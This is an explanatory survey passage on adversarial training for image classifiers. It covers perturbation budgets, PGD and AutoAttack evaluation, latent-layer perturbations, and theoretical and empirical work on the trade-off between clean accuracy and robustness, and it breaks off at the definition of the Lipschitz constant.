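# Accuracy, robustness and the size of perturbations in adversarial training: one budget, or one for each layer or module?

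## Adversarial training and where its perturbations are applied

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small hostile changes in its input. During training, an attack alters each example, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the weakness that this method addresses in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found such a change, usually too slight to see, for every network and image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

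Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. When an optimiser chose the changes to fool the particular network, a standard deviation of about 0.06 was enough to reduce accuracy to zero.

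Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. A linear unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If every input moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so negligible changes to each one add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known example, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, a perturbation of this kind makes a classifier label a picture of a panda "gibbon".

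### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula, which has been the standard statement of the problem since:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$; $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$; $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss; and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

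In practice, the training program attacks each batch of examples, replaces the originals with the altered versions, and makes one ordinary gradient update of the weights before moving to the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result, such an update reduces the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

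A low value of the objective is a strong property because it covers every perturbation in the allowed set, including attacks nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover perturbations outside that set, so the protection depends on how the designer defines the set.

### Norms and budgets

A norm measures the size of $\delta$, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

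The most common budget in this literature is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The perturbation can change every value in the image at once, raising some and lowering others, as long as they all stay within the valid range.

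Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. CIFAR-10, the standard test set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested $\ell_2$ models for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5. Budgets also vary with the data, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget in their tests was 0.3 for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues point out a ceiling on the budget, since an attacker who can move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then recover the label.

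### Finding the perturbation

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps uphill on the loss and returns to the budget after each. In the $\ell_\infty$ case one update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{t}),y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the return to the allowed set. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, in pixel levels, and began from a random point inside the budget. One update then goes as follows.

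1. The program runs the current image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and works backwards to find how the loss would change with each pixel value.
2. It keeps only the sign of each of these derivatives, plus or minus.
3. It moves every pixel value two levels in the direction of its sign.
4. It sets any value that now lies more than eight levels from the original back to exactly eight, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 255.

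If a value that began at 120 has reached 127 and its derivative is positive, step 3 moves it to 129 and step 4 brings it back to 128. PGD-10 repeats the update ten times. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven repetitions, which could move a value fourteen levels if the projection did not limit the change to eight. For $\ell_2$ budgets, the attack commonly divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. The projection then shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

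The single-step version is older. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it spends the whole budget in one move:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y))$$

FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch it attacks, while PGD-10 needs ten of each. If the loss were a linear function of the input, FGSM would find the true $\ell_\infty$ maximum. The loss is often close to linear within a small enough budget, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD then produce similar examples. With a large budget, they produce different examples. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets fitted that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. Single-step training can also lose its robustness abruptly partway through, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

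### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the trained network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated budget.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so the attack has to be stated. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. Each of these is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed on images where a weaker one failed.

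PGD can also fail badly without any outward sign. Croce and Hein traced this to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that it usually maximizes. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it brings the classifier's confidence in the correct label so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, almost as high as clean accuracy. Their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

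That set is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one of them with a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. None of the four is tuned to the model under test, and an image counts as broken if at least one of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It has since become a common test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes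 a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences. Comparing one paper's robust accuracy under PGD-10 with another's under AutoAttack is misleading, because the method tested with the weaker attack looks better than it would under the stronger one.

### Perturbing features instead of the input

So far the perturbation has always gone into the image. But a network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the next layer takes up the result. In the notation of Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, a network of $L$ layers is

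$$f_\theta(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\dots f_1(x)))$$

and $h_l(x)$ stands for the output of layer $l$, with $h_0(x) = x$. These outputs are the network's intermediate features. One can cut the chain after any layer, as Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, did, and write $g_l$ for everything that remains, so that $f_\theta(x) = g_l(h_l(x))$. The same min-max problem with a feature perturbation $\delta_l$ then reads

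$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_l\|_p \le \varepsilon_l} \mathcal{L}\big(g_l(h_l(x)+\delta_l),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Training on this objective is called latent adversarial training. Setting $l = 0$ recovers the original problem. PGD and FGSM still apply, with the gradient taken with respect to $h_l(x)$ instead of $x$. This can add little computation, since the backward pass that computes the input gradient also computes the gradients at the inner layers. A method may also perturb several layers at once, each within its own $\varepsilon_l$.

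The formula hardly changes when the perturbation is applied to features instead of pixels, but the meaning of the budget does. One can judge a change of eight pixel levels by looking at the image, but a change of 0.03 in a feature may be enormous or trivial, depending on how large that layer's outputs are. Training can also alter their scale. Goodfellow and colleagues found that in networks whose hidden units have no upper limit, the activations grew very large, which made a perturbation of fixed size small by comparison.

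The feature objective also differs in that it does not require an attacker to be able to produce the perturbations. A feature perturbation $\delta_l$ is reachable if some allowed change $\delta$ of the input would produce it, that is, if $\delta_l = h_l(x+\delta) - h_l(x)$. Kireev and colleagues deliberately dropped the requirement that perturbations be reachable, because a bound on the features alone is much easier to enforce. The maximum is then taken over a larger set, so at a given $\varepsilon_l$ the network may have to withstand feature changes that no image could cause.

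Researchers disagreed from the start about whether perturbing hidden layers works better than perturbing the input. Szegedy and colleagues, working with a small network on MNIST, improved accuracy only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, and those for the higher layers seemed more useful. Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing the input, and none of their best results with hidden layers involved perturbing the last hidden layer.

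### Size, place and weight

Descriptions of these methods tend to run together the size of the perturbation, the place where it enters and the weight that its loss receives. The training procedure of Kumari and colleagues keeps them apart. It starts from a network that has already had adversarial training and minimises

$$\omega\, J_{\mathrm{input}} + (1-\omega)\, J_{\mathrm{feature}}$$

where $J_{\mathrm{input}}$ is the loss on perturbed images and $J_{\mathrm{feature}}$ the loss on perturbed features. The place is the layer $m$ at which the features change. The size is a budget $\varepsilon$ proportional to how far an attack on the input moves that layer's features on average. The weight is $\omega$.

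Raising $\varepsilon$ makes the altered features harder to classify, while lowering $\omega$ gives the loss on those features more weight. At $\omega = 1$ the feature term vanishes, so its budget $\varepsilon$ has no effect. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the feature term is the loss on the unaltered image, so $\omega$ balances clean examples against attacked ones. An experiment that changes two of these settings together cannot show which one changed the accuracy.

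Park and Lee's method, which has no such weight, perturbs the input and two inner layers in a single pass, with one loss and a value of 8/255 at all three places. They call this value a step size. In a one-step sign attack the step size equals the budget, but in PGD the step size $\alpha$ and the budget $\varepsilon$ are separate parameters.

Some methods set a budget for each module, a group of consecutive layers that they train or perturb as a unit. The budget limits the perturbation of the features that enter the module. In driving systems, "module" more loosely means a whole subsystem, such as perception or planning.

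Researchers have chosen the budgets in three ways. Some set a single budget at the input, and the perturbation then changes as it passes through the layers. Others pick certain layers and give each a fixed budget before training begins. Others adjust each module's budget during training.

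## Why larger input budgets cost clean accuracy, and whether they must

Clean accuracy usually falls as the input budget grows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training lowered it to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 41.9% at that budget, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Leaving half of each training batch unaltered raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%.

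Small training sets are an exception. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST, probably because the altered images acted as extra data. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and on the full training sets clean accuracy generally declined as the budget rose.

The decline in clean accuracy might come from the task itself or from current training methods. Theorems support each explanation, but they mostly concern different tasks.

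### A task in which the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

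The feature $x_1$ is strong because it usually equals the label. The other features are weak. Each is normally distributed, with a mean shifted slightly towards the label and a standard deviation much larger than that shift.

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 leaves the mean at 0.1 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{900} = 1/30$. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

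An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can move every weak feature by $\varepsilon$ against the label. The average moves by the full $\varepsilon$ too, while its noise stays small. Its robust accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\big((\eta-\varepsilon)\sqrt{d}\big) = \Phi\big(30\,(0.1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

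| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 95% |

The strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy at any budget below 1, because a change smaller than 1 cannot flip its sign. The two rules are equally accurate at a budget of about 0.045.

A classifier can also combine them. Against an attack of size 0.05, the best combination adds $2.94\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$ to 90 times the average of the weak features. Its clean accuracy is 99.9% and its robust accuracy at that budget is about 98%, so a small budget barely reduces clean accuracy here. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker can completely remove the weak features' correlation with the label, so they no longer help, and no classifier can do better than 95% under attack.

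The theorem covers budgets of at least $2\eta$, which is 0.2 in this example. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches.

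The proof depends on how often the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. The attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from each weak feature, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. On clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones 5% of the time, and the weak ones are then right. Under attack, it disagrees with them 95% of the time, and the strong feature is then right. The classifier cannot tell these two situations apart from the input. If it follows the strong feature in a share $q$ of disagreements, it gives up $0.05q$ of clean accuracy and gains $0.95q$ of robust accuracy, nineteen times as much. Predicting the opposite label when the strong and weak features agree only makes this trade-off worse.

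This limit applies to every classifier, including one built with full knowledge of the distribution, so neither more data nor a larger network can remove it. But photographs may not resemble the construction. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that tell a handwritten 5 from a 7. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold that depended on the budget. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they included weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This supports the mechanism for linear classifiers on an easy task, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks, which build their own features from the pixels.

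### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of any classifier into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$$

Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$, is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, is the share of examples that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so an allowed perturbation can change the predicted label. For the average of the weak features at a budget of 0.05, the robust error of 6.7% consists of 0.1% natural error and 6.6% boundary error.

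For a fixed classifier, raising $\varepsilon$ doesn't change natural error, but it widens the band around the decision boundary that counts towards boundary error. Training can then reduce boundary error by moving the boundary away from the data. This raises natural error wherever the two classes are too close together for the boundary to stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from both.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%, which is the lowest robust error possible on this task.

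From the decomposition they derived a training method, TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The loss on $f(x)$ and $y$ stands in for natural error, and the loss inside the maximum stands in for boundary error. The second loss compares the outputs for the unaltered and altered images without using the label. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

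Even with the budget fixed at 0.031, raising the weight of the robust loss, $1/\lambda$, lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and raised robust accuracy, under 20 steps of PGD, from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it further to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points. On MNIST, an easier task, the same increase from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

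TRADES also showed that some of the clean accuracy lost in earlier adversarial training could have been kept. With $1/\lambda = 1$ and the architecture used by Mądry and colleagues, it reached 88.6% clean accuracy, compared with 87.3% for their network, and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% under the same attack. Because TRADES did better on both measures, the earlier network must have been short of the best possible trade-off.

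### An exact trade-off in linear regression

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the best possible trade-off for a simpler problem. The task is to predict a number $y = \langle x,\theta_0\rangle + w$, where $x$ is a vector of independent normal features, $\theta_0$ the true weights and $w$ noise. Risk, the average squared error, takes the place of accuracy, and the attacker may add any $\delta$ of $\ell_2$ length up to $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation then has an exact solution:

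$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2$$

The worst perturbation points along the weight vector and adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$ to the size of the error. Smaller weights weaken the attack, but the true weights give the lowest clean risk. The best compromises are all shrunken copies of the true weights, $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ depends on the budget, the noise and the importance given to clean risk.

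Javanmard and colleagues plot a case in which signal and noise are equally strong and the test budget is 0.5. By their formulas, the true weights have a clean risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Shrinking the weights to about 52% of their true size gives the lowest adversarial risk, 1.76, but raises clean risk to 1.23. With noisy labels, minimizing adversarial risk raises clean risk at every budget above zero, even with unlimited data and computing power.

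As the amount of data grows, the trade-off curve of adversarial training approaches the best possible one, but a trade-off remains. When there are fewer examples than weights, adversarial training at small or moderate budgets lowers clean risk. With plentiful data, it starts to raise clean risk at smaller budgets. This agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues saw in neural networks.

### The distance between real image classes

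In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that standard image collections lack the overlap that the Tsipras construction depends on. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

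| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

All these distances exceed twice the budget once a handful of duplicated or very noisy images are removed. This also holds for MNIST at the larger budget of 0.3 that other researchers use. These are minimum distances, and most images have more room. Some methods use that room by giving each example its own budget.

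Yang and colleagues then proved that perfect robustness is possible when classes are separated. If examples of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest example. An example moved by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other, so its label stays correct. The classifier's scores also change gradually, by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual budget. With a budget larger than $r$, the argument fails for some images, because an altered image can be within the budget of two images with different labels.

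The classes in the Tsipras distribution aren't separated. They overlap because the normally distributed features are unbounded, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. The bound also requires a budget of at least $2\eta$, the full distance between the class means on each weak feature, whereas ordinary budgets are far smaller than the measured gaps between image classes.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring separation in finite collections doesn't establish it for all images of dogs and cats. They reason that any nearly identical images with different labels are too rare to appear in the test sets. Their classifier is also impractical because it needs the distance to every possible member of each class, which nobody has. The theorem proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists for separated classes, but it doesn't show how to learn one from 50,000 photographs.

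Their experiments suggest that learning is where current methods fall short. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

They tried to close this gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network, also with dropout, had a clean accuracy of 96.7%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. The most robust TRADES network went from 48.6% to 52.3% robust accuracy, while its clean accuracy stayed near 84.5%, about nine points below ordinary training. Plain adversarial training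 gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Better generalisation helps, but dropout alone leaves most of the CIFAR-10 gap.

### More data and more capacity

If the problem is generalisation, more data should reduce it. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a toy problem in which the robust solution is a staircase-shaped function that takes many training points to learn. In this problem, the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows. People don't have to label the extra points, because an ordinary model trained on a few labelled examples can label them.

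Robust self-training uses this idea. It trains an ordinary model, uses that model to label a large set of unlabelled examples, and then trains a robust model on all the data. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that this removes the trade-off in linear regression. The robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error is equally low. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled photographs from the larger Tiny Images collection, the method improved both clean and robust error over plain adversarial training for every size of labelled set they tried.

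That experiment's baseline was adversarial training, so improving on both errors doesn't mean that the gap to ordinary training has closed. The extra images also seem essential. When Yang and colleagues ran robust self-training on only the labelled CIFAR-10 data, it gained up to 1.6 points of clean accuracy over adversarial training but lost 1.8 to 3.9 points of robustness.

The theorems of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Javanmard and colleagues are compatible, although both concern linear regression and the first removes a trade-off that the second shows to be permanent. They differ in how perturbations affect the best predictor. Javanmard and colleagues let the attacker change $x$ while $y$ stays the same, so even the true weights make larger errors under attack. For Raghunathan and colleagues, the best robust error equals the standard error, which is possible only if the allowed perturbations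 don't harm the best predictor. Extra data can teach a model to ignore such harmless perturbations, but it can't restore information that the attacker can destroy.

A model may also be too simple to be robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks on which simple classifiers can be accurate but only more complex ones can be robust as well. For linear classifiers on one such task, the two risks, here the shares of examples misclassified, satisfy

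$$\text{robust risk} + (\text{standard risk})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. If $\gamma$ were one half, a standard risk of 1% would force a robust risk of at least 90%. A richer class of functions escapes this limit. It doesn't escape the Tsipras bound, which covers classifiers of any complexity. On CIFAR-10, the high accuracy on attacked training images suggests that capacity to fit the data is no longer the main obstacle, although a larger network may still generalise better.

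### The October 2026 theorem on geometric accuracy

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study two-class tasks and place no limit on the classifier's complexity. A classifier can be any region of the input space, with points inside it labelled 1 and points outside labelled 0. They compare the Bayes classifier $A_0$, which gives each point its more probable label and so has the lowest possible clean error, with $A_\varepsilon$, a region that minimises the worst-case error at budget $\varepsilon$.

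By geometric accuracy they mean the Hausdorff distance between the two regions, which is the farthest that any point of one lies from the nearest point of the other. They measure it within a bounded part of the space and prove that

$$d(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

If the boundary of $A_0$ is smooth enough, the bound improves to $C_1\varepsilon$. Cutting the budget to a quarter then cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas with a rougher boundary the bound would only halve. Examples in the paper indicate that neither rate can be improved in general.

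The theorem assumes that the probability densities of the two classes are continuous and that at least one of them is positive at every point. Near the boundary of $A_0$, the densities may change only at a limited rate, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The boundary may have corners but no cusps. For the faster rate with an $\ell_2$ attacker, the boundary's direction must also change at a limited rate, which rules out corners. Other norms require a corresponding condition, which for $\ell_\infty$ permits certain polygons.

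These conditions exclude the case that Yang and colleagues studied, in which an empty gap separates the classes. The two densities are equal at the boundary of $A_0$ and their sum is positive, so both classes occur there. The theorem of Morris and colleagues therefore concerns overlapping classes, for which even the best classifier makes mistakes.

The bound has limited practical use for high-dimensional inputs such as photographs. In the smooth case, $C_1$ is the number of inputs multiplied by a factor that depends on the data and the norm. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number of inputs times the budget is about 96, while no two images differ by more than 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Unless the other factor is tiny, the bound is too loose to restrict anything. A companion theorem for finite data requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$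 lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, this number has thousands of digits. The distance between regions also doesn't determine the difference in clean accuracy, because the same shift of a boundary matters more where many examples lie close to it.

### What remains in dispute

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data, the perturbations or the permitted classifiers. Researchers do disagree about whether the trade-off is inevitable for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the fall in clean accuracy may inevitably result from the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" in image classification and attributed it to current training methods.

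Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of that reply. They noted that even if a perfect robust classifier exists for a benchmark, the best current models may get their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training removes. People score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore such features. So the two groups can agree that today's networks lose accuracy when trained for robustness and still disagree about whether future ones must. For the usual budgets, the measured distances support Yang and colleagues' view that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images in these collections, but they don't show whether anyone can train one that works on new images.

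### The gap in published models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose. It covers all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard, in four tracks, each with its own dataset and budget. For each model, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of the robust one, so a negative number is a loss.

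He compared robust models with the best ordinary model, the median one, and the best one published by the same year as the robust model, all taken from the public rankings of Papers with Code, a website that collects benchmark results. He also compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture. In the table below, the ten most robust models are compared with ordinary models trained without extra data. The last column averages over all robust models for which Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture (41, 9, 10 and 30 models, from top to bottom). CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

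| Track | Mean clean accuracy, ten most robust | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same architecture, all matched models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | −5.05 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | −4.90 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | −15.13 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | −4.56 | −8.52 |

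The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task. At the same budget, the ten most robust models lose three to four times as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The measured loss depends nearly as much on which ordinary model they are compared with. On ImageNet, it is 13 points against the best ordinary model and less than 5 against the median one.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has changed unevenly over the years. On the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255, the mean clean accuracy of robust models was 87.1% for models published in 2018, 84.6% for 2020, 93.2% for 2023 and 91.4% for 2024. The accuracy of the best ordinary model rose from 93.6% in 2018 to 99.5% in 2020 and then stayed there. The gap between the best ordinary model and the robust mean grew from 6.4 points to 14.9, narrowed to 6.3 and then widened to 8.1. On ImageNet, it has shrunk more steadily, from 30.0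 points in 2020 to 13.7 in 2024. The newest robust model in the benchmark dates from 2024, so these figures don't reflect any progress since then.

These differences don't isolate the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. The best ordinary models often have different architectures from the robust ones, and about a quarter of the robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used additional training data. The rankings include only 20 to 22 ordinary models for the CIFAR datasets, so adding or removing one can shift the median. Matching by architecture helps, but 94 of the 184 matches are substitutes. For WideResNet-70-16, for example, Bunzel had to use the published accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. With this substitution, one robust model on the $\ell_2$ track scores 0.17 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 might well have beaten it. Even exact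 matches can differ in training recipe, because the ordinary results come from published papers and model collections. Tsipras and colleagues changed the budget while keeping the network the same, so their experiments are better evidence of the budget's own effect.

The leaderboard better shows how far the trade-off curve has moved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a harder test. Larger networks and better training have raised both numbers, so much of the early loss of clean accuracy at that budget was avoidable. The *VanillaBench* model's clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, and nobody has shown how much of this gap is avoidable.

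## What happens to a perturbation inside the network

Unlike pixels, features have no fixed scale, and the earlier layers determine which changes can reach them. A budget that suits one layer can therefore be far too large or far too small for the next.

### How layers stretch and shrink perturbations

The Lipschitz constant measures how much a function can stretch a perturbation. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define the constant of a function $f$ as the smallest $L$ for which all inputs $x$ and $x'$ satisfy

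$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

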